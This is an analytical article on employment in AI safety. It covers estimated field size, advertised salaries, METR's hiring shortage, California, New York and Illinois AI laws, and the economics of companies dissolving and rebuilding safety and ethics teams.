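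Suppose a tester at Norvane, a frontier developer in California, finds that a new model could help a novice shut down hospitals across a region. If she has good reason to think that dozens of people could die, SB 53 lets her take her evidence to the attorney general and bars Norvane from dismissing her for it. The law wouldn't protect an engineer who discovered the same thing while fixing a fault in the model's code, or the tester if she sent her evidence to METR.

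## Who is hiring now, for which jobs and at what pay?

By the most careful public count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, and employers have advertised many more posts since. Frontier developers and the non-profits that test their models offer researchers salaries of up to half a million dollars. Enforcement and policy posts pay much less. Thousands of people apply for a few dozen places on the best-known training schemes.

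### How many people do this work?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field has about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in other roles, counted as full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one). It lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research and 49 that work on policy, governance and advocacy, and adds up the estimated staff at each. Each estimate is an "intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

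The guesses are least reliable for the largest companies. The author put Google DeepMind at 30, and a reader replied that its safety team had more than 40 people. Neither number seems to include the 90-person responsibility group that Google later moved out of DeepMind, although that group also tests models for dangers. The author counted only teams that do technical safety research full time, which leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on it. The list also overcounted one organisation by including it twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

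Another reader noticed that the author's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, perhaps because the author kept finding organisations that had existed for some time. If that continues, the reader suggested, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the estimate of 600, or 900 to 1,200.

Alumni figures from the MATS fellowship also suggest that 1,100 is an undercount of the field. The programme reports that roughly 360 of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which would be a third of those 1,100 workers. That share is possible, and the alumni figure is probably the more recent of the two, but a larger field seems more likely.

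Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The post's growth rates, 21 per cent a year for technical staff and 30 per cent for the rest, would give about 1,400 people by the end of the year. Those rates are probably too low, because the post's model assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. The post's totals, 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40 per cent a year, though part of that rise comes from a more thorough search. Doubling the technical count and applying the 40 per cent rate gives about 2,400. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is therefore 1,400 to 2,400 people, though it rests on one person's spreadsheet.

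All these totals leave out most ethics, trust and safety, and corporate governance staff. In October 2022, X had more than twice as many contract moderators as there were people in the 2025 count for all of AI safety.

### Did AI safety jobs really grow by 91 per cent?

Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, said at the company's Talent Connect conference in late September 2026 that AI safety jobs had grown 91 per cent in a year. Business Insider reported the figure, and outlets in several countries repeated it, but LinkedIn does not appear to have published the data behind it.

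The 91 per cent figure almost certainly measures growth in vacancies. Exame and another Ukrainian site, InternetUA, both describe it that way, while the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo calls it growth in hiring demand. None of them reports that companies hired 91 per cent more people.

Vacancies can nearly double while the workforce grows much more slowly. Suppose Norvane, the invented company, had 100 safety staff, then advertised 10 extra posts last year and 19 this year, a 90 per cent rise in vacancies. If it filled every post and nobody left, its staff grew from 110 to 129 this year, or 17 per cent.

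A count of vacancies also depends on how employers write their advertisements. METR used to advertise separately for research engineers, machine-learning researchers and leaders of research streams, but has since merged these advertisements into one, according to its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement. A count of advertisements would have suggested that METR's demand for researchers had fallen by two-thirds, when it wanted at least as many people as before. Conversely, a post that a company lists in three cities could be counted as three vacancies.

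No report of the 91 per cent figure gives the number of vacancies at the start or the end, so the size of the increase is unclear. LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. If 1 per cent of those were for safety work, there were about 2,100 safety postings a year, and growth of 91 per cent would mean about 1,900 more. If the share was a tenth of 1 per cent, it would mean about 190 more.

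The category is also broad. Segye Ilbo's description covers technical research, policy-making and building safeguards into products. Glavcom's includes checking that products comply with safety requirements, and it notes an overlap with cybersecurity. An employer could therefore add to the total by advertising a security or compliance job under a new title.

LinkedIn also ranks the fastest-growing jobs by the changes members make to their own profiles, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn Shares Data on Rising Job Roles*. This comes closer to measuring hires. The top ten in the United States for 2023 to 2025 included AI engineers, AI consultants, data annotators and AI researchers, but no safety job. This suggests that safety staff were still few, though it may only mean that their job titles vary too much to show up in such a ranking.

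LinkedIn's other AI figures are no better documented. In October 2026 it estimated that AI had helped create about 2 million jobs. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* that the release had no methodology section and gave no time period or geography for the estimate.

Even so, a rise in safety vacancies is believable. According to LinkedIn, American postings for AI jobs of all kinds roughly doubled between 2023 and August 2026, or grew about 26 per cent a year. Safety vacancies therefore seem to be growing much faster than AI vacancies in general, though more slowly than two other new specialities in the same announcement. Postings for "forward-deployed" experts, who install AI systems at customers' offices, rose by 226 per cent, and postings for AI forensic analysts, who investigate incidents, rose by 169 per cent. The announcement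 came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and such an incident gives many companies a reason to advertise for people who can test and contain AI agents.

### What do the jobs involve, and what do they pay?

The best-paid jobs are for people who run experiments on models. Anthropic is advertising for alignment engineers and scientists, who work on making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In one sample project, the researcher trains a model to defeat a safety technique and then measures how well the existing defences hold up. OpenAI wants a researcher to develop protections against extreme future threats, using methods including alignment research and the study of models' inner workings. The job title refers to risk mitigation, but the work and pay are close to those of the Anthropic jobs.

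The highest pay offered in the field is up to $579,000, for a security job at the non-profit METR (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*). METR handles secret information from several competing developers, so a break-in could lead them to stop cooperating.

| Employer and job | Advertised salary | On top of the salary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, application security engineer | $328,000–579,000 | Benefits, no equity | METR |
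| METR, member of technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | Benefits, no equity | METR |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigation researcher | $380,000–500,000 | Equity | Segye Ilbo |
| Anthropic, alignment engineer or scientist | $350,000–500,000 | Not reported | Segye Ilbo |
| OpenAI, data scientist on a safety team | Up to $325,000 | Not reported | InternetUA |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst | Up to $285,000 | Not reported | InternetUA |
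| MATS, independent research resident | $155,000–285,000 | Benefits and computing power | cleverhack |
| Google, child and family safety policy | Up to $239,000 | Bonus of up to 20% and shares | InternetUA |
| Meta, programme manager for integrity governance, risk and compliance | Up to $209,000 | Bonus and shares | InternetUA |

The fairest comparison is between two jobs at the same company. The top salary for Anthropic's enforcement analyst, whose work includes child protection, is 57 per cent of the top salary for an alignment researcher. At OpenAI, the safety data scientist's top salary is 65 per cent of the risk researcher's. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. With a full bonus, pay for Google's policy post would be about $287,000, roughly the same as the Anthropic analyst's maximum, excluding shares in both cases.

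These ranges are for particular vacancies, and most new recruits won't start at the top. They also exclude the lowest-paid workers in the field, the contract moderators, who work for outsourcing firms.

Most safety researchers' salaries look high beside those for AI jobs in general. *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars* (Royle, 2026) reported LinkedIn's median US salaries of $177,000 for AI jobs and $80,000 for other jobs. The median was $166,000 for AI engineers and $236,000 for companies' heads of AI. Even the lowest salary in Anthropic's range for alignment researchers is about twice the median for AI jobs. But LinkedIn's figures cover employers of every size across the country, while the frontier developers pay Californian salaries and compete with one another for the same few people.

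A better comparison is with capabilities researchers at the same companies, who work on making models more powerful. The two groups' advertised salaries are probably close. METR recruits people who could do either kind of work at a frontier developer, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Advertised salaries are a poor guide to what the most sought-after researchers earn, though, because much of their pay comes as shares that they negotiate individually. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that offers on that scale were for a very small number of senior people. No offer of that size to a safety researcher seems to have become public.

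Corporate AI governance staff are at the lower-paid end of the table. Meta's programme manager job is the closest example, and the top of its pay range is still 18 per cent above LinkedIn's median for AI jobs. Governance staff at a bank or an insurer may earn less, since their employers aren't competing with OpenAI for them.

Frontier developers also pay well for some expertise outside engineering. Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Transformer, 2026) lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, philosophy or political science, which Ford put at $80,000 to $124,000 depending on the subject. Microsoft's ethics team included philosophers when the company began to shrink it in 2022. The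 recruits of 2026 were mostly well-known academics, so their success is weak evidence of a junior ethicist's prospects.

### METR's shortage

In the summer of 2026 METR had 35 employees and could not find enough researchers, even with salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was limited by talent, not money, and that ideally she would make the team many times larger. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (JRJ, 2026), a Chinese summary, gives the fullest account of the interview. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

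METR's finances support her claim about money. The nonprofit has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That would cover 35 salaries for about five years at the midpoint of its advertised range for researchers, though benefits, offices and computing would shorten the period.

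METR also seems to be short of people. Its advertisement for *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, one of the jobs it later merged, offered pay of $250,000 to $450,000, and a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The pay range for the merged post is 12 to 14 per cent higher. In another advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR said it was open to paying exceptional researchers much more than the stated range.

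METR gave its donors a more cheerful account. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, "strong interest from candidates" allowed it to hire excellent researchers, some from leading doctoral programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. Organisations want to show their donors progress, and a founder who talks to the press about unfilled jobs is also advertising them. Both accounts can be accurate if METR attracts plenty of applicants, hires the few who meet its standard and still has far more work than its staff can do.

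METR may struggle to hire partly because it can't make up for the unvested shares that recruits leave behind. Chris Painter, its president, said its pay was close to the companies' but came without equity. METR also takes no money from frontier developers or their employees, which protects its independence but excludes the richest donors in the industry. The advertised jobs are on site in Berkeley, which rules out people who can't move there.

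METR's workload is meanwhile growing. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access to its offices and researchers similar to that of employees, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If METR still has 35 people, about one in six would be working with a single company.

### How can there be a shortage when companies dissolve safety teams?

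Companies reassigned the members of most dissolved safety teams, so those people did not enter the labour market. Many of the people who did leave OpenAI found senior jobs quickly, so METR had to compete for them with Anthropic and well-funded start-ups.

Many people who lost their jobs in the ethics layoffs of 2022 and 2023 had different skills from those METR is looking for. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the staff they needed. Their greatest shortage was of senior researchers who could set a research agenda and supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation without spare supervisors cannot grow, even if it has money and plenty of junior applicants.

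The interviewees most wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, choose projects of the right size and drop the ones that won't work, without constant guidance. They also wanted people who could quickly find their way around a large codebase. Companies can't easily test for these qualities in an interview, so they rely on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. A designer from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team might be good at spotting how a product could hurt someone but have nobody in this small circle to vouch for her.

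Frontier developers fill many of their safety jobs internally. MATS Research distinguishes research jobs, which test new ideas, from implementation jobs, in which engineers build a safety measure into a product without making the product worse at coding or following instructions. Developers usually give implementation jobs to their own engineers, who already know the systems. Jobs filled this way increase the amount of safety work at a company but aren't open to people who have just left another company.

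Beginners, by contrast, face heavy competition for places. The selective full-time training programmes accept about 3 to 10 per cent of applicants, according to estimates that cleverhack collected, and the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000, which would be roughly 32 people. Thousands of others want to enter the field, but employers are short of people to train them and complain that they can't find anyone to hire. MATS now offers salaried residencies of 6 to 24 months to as many as 30 researchers a year. These residencies may add to the supply of independent researchers, but not soon.

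Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding agents than juniors did, because they noticed when the agents' code was badly designed. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Employers may then want even more senior engineers, who are already scarce, while having fewer entry-level jobs in which to train their successors.

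Governance employers, by contrast, complain that many strong technical candidates don't know how a government department works or how an official turns a proposal into a rule. These employers need staff who have worked in government and can explain technical matters to people who don't share their views. Former ethics staff should have an advantage in the second skill, since they spent years persuading sceptical colleagues, but few of them did that work in government.

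Besides the lack of people, internal headcount limits are an obstacle to hiring. Some large organisations told MATS Research that these limits kept them from hiring, although they had the capacity to take on more staff. METR has the opposite problem, with permission and money to hire but no supervisors.

MATS trains people for these jobs, so it benefits if people believe candidates need more training. It calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. It hasn't formally checked how well the predictions in its previous report, from 2024, held up. But METR's researchers independently described the same shortage, and the high salaries are consistent with it.

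### What does the law add to demand?

Laws on frontier AI now require developers to write documents, report incidents and, in one American state, submit to audits, but none sets a minimum number of safety staff.

| Rules | Timing | Main duties | Duty to employ staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No minimum |
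| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No known minimum |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No known minimum; needs outside auditors |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | "Adequate" staff, with no number |

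California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal arrangements for carrying it out, but the company designs those arrangements. The law's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on these risks, and a company that gave this work to outside consultants might have almost no such staff.

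New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Its shorter deadline is the more demanding part. A developer must report an incident that begins on a Friday evening to the state by Monday evening, so it needs someone on duty over the weekend who can recognise one. A few people on a rota could do that, and most could be lawyers, security engineers or compliance staff rather than safety researchers.

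The Illinois law creates a more direct source of jobs. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. METR's recent work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the labour involved. According to Mother Jones, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company estimating how much AI was speeding up its research, a total of 44 person-weeks. If the law covered eight developers and each audit took as much work, the audits would occupy about eight people full time, which is less than 1 per cent of the field but equal to nearly a quarter of METR's staff.

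An audit of whether a company follows its own framework may need fewer researchers and more accountants than METR's study did. Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, and if AI audits work the same way, METR would have to relax its ban on taking developers' money or leave the work to others. Painter thinks clear regulation would help METR recruit, because more people might leave the companies for METR if it had an established role. He expects the field to grow very quickly once there is an industry or government standard. Until then, as Mother Jones notes, evaluators get only the access that companies choose to give them.

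The audits could also create work inside the companies, since staff would have to keep records and answer the auditors' questions. These would mostly be governance jobs, which pay closer to Meta's $209,000 than to Anthropic's $500,000. Earlier studies found that ethics staff use new laws to argue for bigger budgets, so a legal duty to produce a document may also lead to jobs the law doesn't mention.

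The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring companies to have safety staff. Its signatories promise adequate resources for the people who manage severe risks, and model evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question, such as biology for biological weapons. A signatory that dissolved its evaluation team and hired nobody to do the work would have trouble keeping either promise. One that cut the team from forty people to thirty could argue that thirty was adequate, and the EU's AI Office would have to find evidence that it wasn't.

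## What does the turnover show about how companies value this expertise?

A company can save money by closing a safety or ethics team and later advertising for the same skills, if the gap is long enough for the saved salaries to exceed the cost of recruiting a new team. The reversal doesn't necessarily mean its managers can't decide what the work is worth.

### What a company loses with a trained team

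In 1962 the American economist Walter Oi described labour as a "quasi-fixed" factor of production. A company pays wages while someone works there, but it pays to find and train that person at the start and can't get that money back. Oi treated this upfront spending as an investment in the workforce, according to *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), a post on the blog Uneasy Money that quotes the original article.

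In *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, Oi (1983) explains that a company should hire someone only if the value of their work covers the wage plus a yearly share of the upfront cost of finding and training them. Once it has spent that money, it gains by keeping them as long as their work is worth more than the wage alone. Suppose a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, and finding and training her costs another $450,000. If she stays for three years, the yearly share is $150,000, ignoring interest. The company should hire her only if her work is worth at least $650,000 a year, but should keep her as long as it is worth more than $500,000.

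A layoff is therefore better evidence than a hiring freeze of how a company values its staff. Managers may freeze hiring because a newcomer would be worth less than $650,000 a year, but they have reason to lay off trained staff only if they think those employees are worth less than their pay, or if the company urgently needs cash. OpenAI and Meta mostly moved the members of dissolved teams to other jobs in the company, which keeps some of the benefit of having found and trained them. This suggests that executives still wanted the employees even though they no longer wanted the unit.

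How much a departure costs a company also depends on the kind of skill. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many companies, from specific training, which helps mainly at the company that provides it. Rivals bid up the wages of people with general skills, so workers collect the return on that training and pay for it through lower wages while they learn. Companies share the cost of specific training and lose their share when a trained worker leaves. Becker also counted recruiting employees and finding out what they are good at as specific investments.

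Every frontier developer can use the skill of testing a model for biological dangers, so it is fairly general, but an ethics worker's knowledge of which engineer has the most influence in a product team is useless anywhere else. Becker quoted the economist Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, although he could not earn half that salary elsewhere. Some ethics workers may be in the same position, so their weaker prospects after a layoff don't prove that they were worth little to the employer who cut them.

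Some workers also accept less money for work they care about. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist and found that jobs with more scientific freedom tended to pay less. The result disappears without that comparison, presumably because the ablest people get more of both pay and freedom. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they varied widely in how much extra pay they would want for a job that restricted publishing. Some would have accepted the restriction for no extra pay, while abler and better-trained scientists wanted more.

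If safety researchers resemble these biologists, a company that dissolves a team but keeps its members on the same salaries has made their jobs worse. A researcher who accepted $500,000 to work on controlling AI may want $600,000 to work on a chatbot, or may leave. She could leave months after the reorganisation, and the managers who planned it may never count her departure among its effects.

### The keep-or-cut calculation

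Suppose Norvane, the invented company, has a team of 20 people who look for dangerous faults in its models. The team costs $10 million a year. Closing it for 18 months would save $15 million, and rebuilding it afterwards would cost $9 million in recruitment, training, higher pay and colleagues' time. Norvane would save $6 million overall, so it would come out ahead unless the team would have prevented at least that much expected loss.

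Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a serious accident would cost Norvane $300 million, and the team would have lowered the probability of one over the 18 months by two percentage points, the team was worth 2 per cent of $300 million, or $6 million, and Norvane breaks even by closing it. If the team would have lowered the probability by more than that, closing it loses money on average, even though the company will probably get through the 18 months without an accident.

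Rebuilding a team costs as much as running it for 0.9 years, so a company that cuts a team and rebuilds it within about 11 months loses money even if the team would have prevented nothing in that time.

Suppose rebuilding the team takes a further year, during which Norvane pays half the salaries on average and the half-built team prevents nothing. The company saves another $5 million. If the danger is the same as before, the extra year without protection adds $4 million in expected losses, so the delay still saves money overall. But companies usually rebuild a team because they have become more worried. If Norvane's new models are more capable, and a full team would have lowered the probability of an accident by five percentage points that year, the delay adds $15 million in expected losses, and closing the team was a bad decision.

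Harm to outsiders weakens a company's financial reason to keep the team. Suppose the accident would disable hospitals' computers, and Norvane would bear only $100 million of the $300 million loss, through fines and lost sales. A team that lowered the probability of the accident by four percentage points would save Norvane $4 million in expected losses, less than the $6 million it gains by closing the team. Closing the team would also add $8 million to outsiders' expected losses, which Norvane does not have to record in its accounts.

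| Invented case | Salaries saved | Rebuilding cost | Company's expected loss | Company's gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lowers the risk by 1 point | $15m | $9m | $3m | $3m |
| Team lowers the risk by 2 points | $15m | $9m | $6m | 0 |
| 2 points, slow rebuild, same danger | $20m | $9m | $10m | $1m |
| 2 points, slow rebuild, greater danger | $20m | $9m | $21m | –$10m |
| 4 points, company bears all the harm | $15m | $9m | $12m | –$6m |
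| 4 points, company bears a third | $15m | $9m | $4m | $2m |

Real losses can be far larger than $300 million. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hidden the risks, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. A team costing $10 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of such a bill by only 0.06 percentage points.

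On those numbers, any company of Meta's size should employ several such teams. One reason it might not is that nobody can measure a change of one in 1,700. Another is that the penalty comes long after the decision. The states sued in 2023 over products that Meta had been building for years, and the payments will continue into the 2030s. A manager who closed a team to meet this year's budget would probably have moved on by then. A third reason is that each year's payment would be less than 1 per cent of Meta's revenue, which Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put at $201 billion for 2025.

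The Meta case also shows why employing experts isn't enough. According to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had worked on safety at Facebook, testified that the company's own research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than it disclosed. If executives ignore such research, it can become evidence against the company and increase what it eventually pays. A company can limit that liability by acting on what its researchers find or by stopping the research, but only acting on the findings protects users.

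### Five readings of the turnover

Each of five readings of the turnover leads to different expectations about pay, headcount, authority and timing.

| Reading | Pay | Headcount | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies place a low value on the work | Low or falling | Deeper cuts than elsewhere, no rebuilding | Little | Cuts when money is short |
| They value it but can easily replace the staff | Good | Falls, then recovers quickly | Stays with the post | Cuts when savings exceed the rebuilding cost |
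| Demand follows scandal and law | Rises and falls with outside pressure | Rises after a scandal or new law, then shrinks | As much as regulators require | Tracks outside events |
| The work has moved elsewhere in the company | Steady | Steady in total, though specialist teams close | Moves with the staff | Tracks reorganisations |
| Fast-growing companies are unstable | Follows the company's | All kinds of team open and close often | Changes with each new manager | Unrelated to safety |

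These readings can be true of different workers at the same company, so it helps to take each kind of worker separately.

### Technical safety researchers

Companies value these researchers' skills. Frontier developers advertise pay of up to $500,000 a year for them, and rivals hired several of those who left OpenAI in 2024 within weeks or months of their departure.

Some employers can replace safety staff more easily than others. OpenAI hired a head for its Preparedness team from Anthropic within weeks of advertising, whereas METR has money but can't fill its research posts. A company that can offer valuable shares may therefore make less effort to keep its safety staff, because it expects to be able to hire more. When it hires them from competitors and non-profits, those organisations bear part of the cost of replacing the staff it lost.

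Fast growth and impatient managers also explain some of the turnover. In June 2026 Meta recruited the team behind Virtue AI, a start-up whose software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. About four months later it parted with the three founders and other members of the team, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. A Meta spokesman blamed differences in working styles and said the company remained committed to safety work. Under Oi's rule, a company that has just paid to recruit experts should keep them unless the relationship has gone badly wrong, so this episode is hard to explain as a judgement about safety. Meta used the same method this year to hire Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build AI agents, so it wasn't treating safety as a special case.

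It is harder to say whether the work has moved or shrunk. Most members of OpenAI's dissolved teams stayed at the company at first, which fits the idea that the work moved. But Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024, which suggests that the work shrank, although later hiring may have made up the loss.

The evidence that companies value this expertise highly is weakest when it comes to authority. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the group that advises them on catastrophic risk. In October the company dismissed three researchers whose skills its rivals would probably pay a great deal for. One of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote, without giving details, that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Even if OpenAI is right that the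 dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, the researchers' market value did not protect them once managers stopped trusting them.

### Ethics staff

Twitter's layoffs are the clearest sign of a company placing little value on this expertise, because the ethics team lost a far larger share of its people than the company did and nobody rebuilt it. Microsoft and Meta are weaker examples, since both moved most of the people affected into other jobs.

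The rise and fall of ethics teams also fits the idea that demand for this expertise follows outside pressure. Companies hired for this work when trust in technology was falling, and some cut it when revenue became the bigger worry. Ali and colleagues cite a term from research on organisations, "ceremonial props", for employees whom a company hires mainly to look legitimate. Such employees would matter less to the company once outsiders stopped paying attention. But Ali and colleagues reject the idea that ethics work is only for show, because their interviewees did get some products changed, and most of the product teams they dealt with were agreeable.

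Ali and colleagues also heard that much depends on the chief executive. Dave, who started one company's AI ethics work, said someone advised him early on that getting the chief executive to name an ethics measure among the company's main goals "would have just changed everything". If an ethics team had that backing, the company would have a reason to keep it even when there was no scandal.

Ethics staff who moved to product teams are the hardest to assess. Companies don't publish how much of these employees' time still goes to ethics, so outsiders can't tell whether the work moved with them.

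### Trust and safety, and governance

Easy replacement best explains the turnover among content moderators, since companies can hand much of their work to contractors or software. That turnover is therefore weak evidence of whether a company cares about abuse on its platform. X's treatment of its safety engineers, who build the tools that find abuse, is better evidence. X cut them far more deeply than its moderators, and later announced a hiring plan only for moderators. X seems to place a low value on prevention.

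Governance jobs are more secure for now because the new laws require the work, although governance staff earn less than researchers and seldom decide whether a model launches. Few companies seem to have closed an AI governance team, but the profession is young, and lawmakers have so far been adding duties. It is unclear what would happen to these jobs if lawmakers began removing those duties, as they already have for sustainability staff in Europe.

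### What happened to diversity and sustainability staff

Companies also expanded their diversity and sustainability teams under public pressure, and the records for both are better than those for AI ethics.

American companies had more than 20,000 diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) jobs by early 2023, more than double the number five years earlier. Much of the growth followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. By May 2025 employers had cut more than 2,600 of these jobs, or about 13 per cent, according to *Corporate America's retreat from DEI has eliminated thousands of jobs* (Aspan, 2025), which used data from the workforce analysts Revelio Labs. The profession was still much larger than in 2018.

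At more than 600 companies that were laying people off, 33 per cent of people in diversity jobs left, compared with 21 per cent of other staff, according to a Revelio analysis reported by Fortune (2023). Turnover among diversity staff had slowly risen above that of other staff since 2020, so ordinary instability can't explain all of the gap. The 33 per cent may include people who resigned because they saw layoffs coming, as well as those laid off. This comparison is missing for AI safety teams, but if someone found a similar gap between safety staff and other engineers at frontier developers, it would be hard to call the turnover in safety teams normal.

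Companies renamed many diversity jobs, and Target and Walmart now talk about "belonging". But in Aspan's data, advertisements that mention belonging, culture or social impact have fallen a long way since 2022, along with those using the old titles, so some of the work has probably stopped rather than continued under a new name.

Most people who left diversity jobs also left the field. Revelio Labs' *The Rise and Fall of DEI in Corporate America* (2025) found that 55 per cent of the leavers it traced took other kinds of job at new organisations and 38 per cent moved to other functions at the same company, so at most 7 per cent found another diversity job elsewhere. The best-known technical safety researchers have mostly changed employers but stayed in the field. AI ethics staff may be more like diversity staff, since the best-known of them found fewer equivalent jobs, but no one has tracked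 the rest.

Sustainability staff are a milder example. The number of chief sustainability officers at listed American companies grew from 29 in 2011 to 216 in 2025, then fell to 193 by July 2026. It fell mainly because companies didn't replace those who left, according to Trellis, a news and research company for the profession. Unfilled posts attract less attention than layoffs. OpenAI reduced its leadership in the same way when it went seven months without a dedicated head of Preparedness.

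The recruiters who count these executives think the work has spread through companies. Eighty per cent of the chiefs whom Weinreb Group (2026) surveyed said their budgets had grown or held steady since January 2025. Their teams still averaged about 20 people, according to ESG Dive. However, these answers come from chiefs who still have jobs. Companies that lost a chief and didn't appoint another were the most likely to have cut the budget, and they had nobody in that post to answer.

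Other surveys found that sustainability teams were losing influence even where the work continued. Miljö & Utveckling's *Så ser hållbarhetsyrket ut 2026* found that the share of teams that reported directly to the chief executive or the board fell from 48 to 42 per cent in a year, while the share of organisations without a separate sustainability budget rose from 32 to 44 per cent. The share of American sustainability chiefs who report to the legal department rose from 10 to 21 per cent after 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis described in Exame's *Como agenda de risco climático mudou perfil de executivos* (2026). Google made a similar move when it transferred its AI responsibility team to global affairs, away from the people who build products and towards those who manage outside threats to the company.

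*Sustainability chiefs may be far from extinct, but their decline still matters* (2026), a Financial Times column published in The Irish Times, disputes the claim that other departments can now be trusted with sustainability. It cites an EY analysis of more than 600 companies, about 90 per cent of which had targets for cutting emissions, but only 20 per cent had a concrete plan for meeting them. The columnist argues that specialists can concentrate on a distant goal more easily than executives dealing with immediate problems. The same argument applies to an engineer who has a launch deadline and a vague duty to think about catastrophic risk.

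The best evidence that demand for this expertise follows law comes from German-speaking countries, after the EU loosened its rules on sustainability reporting. Median pay for full-time sustainability managers fell by 5.3 per cent in 2025, while German wages in general rose by 2.1 per cent, according to Haufe's *Nachhaltigkeit unter Druck*, which reports on a survey of 740 people. Large companies' median sustainability staff fell from 6.0 full-time posts to 4.9, and budgets shrank by 22 to 42 per cent, depending on company size. Politics and the economy also turned against such spending. Still, AI governance staff whose jobs depend on reporting rules have reason to worry that they could lose those jobs if the rules are dropped.

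Chief executives matter as well as laws. *Mindre snack*, in Miljö & Utveckling, reports a Trellis survey in which 46 per cent of large companies had added sustainability staff and money over two years and 25 per cent had cut them, and says that budgets closely followed the chief executive's interest. That supports the view that AI ethics teams also depend on a senior protector.

The comparison with diversity officers is limited, because technical safety researchers often know how to build the company's main product and diversity officers usually don't. This puts the researchers in a stronger position in a downturn. American politicians have also attacked diversity programmes. While seeking approval for a $20 billion merger, Verizon promised a regulator that it would have no diversity roles. No AI developer is known to have closed a safety team to please a government, and recent laws encourage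 safety work.

### Does high pay prove that companies value safety?

A company that pays a researcher half a million dollars expects her work to be worth at least that much, so it does value her skills.

A safety researcher's salary mostly reflects what other employers would pay. Becker's theory implies that companies have to match rivals' offers to people with general skills, whatever they want those skills for. Many safety researchers could also make models more capable, so competition for capabilities researchers raises their pay too. A developer that cared little about safety would still have to pay its safety researchers the market rate.

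Pay and influence can also move in opposite directions. Altiorem's *State of the Sustainability Profession 2026* (2026) reports that, in the Trellis survey, average salaries rose by 6 per cent for sustainability managers and 8 per cent for directors, but fell by 1 per cent for the most senior sustainability executives, who have the best chance of influencing a board. Meanwhile, fewer sustainability teams reported to the top of the company.

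Giving a safety team the authority to delay launches can cost a company more than the team's salaries. Suppose Norvane loses $20 million of profit for every month that a new model is late. If its 20-person safety team delays a launch by three weeks, that decision costs about $14 million, more than the team's $10 million annual budget. A company can therefore want excellent safety researchers and pay them generously, but still refuse them the power to delay anything. Their research may improve the product, and the company can decide each time whether to follow their advice. So high salaries don't show how much employers would give up for safety.

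### Does dissolving a team prove contempt for safety?

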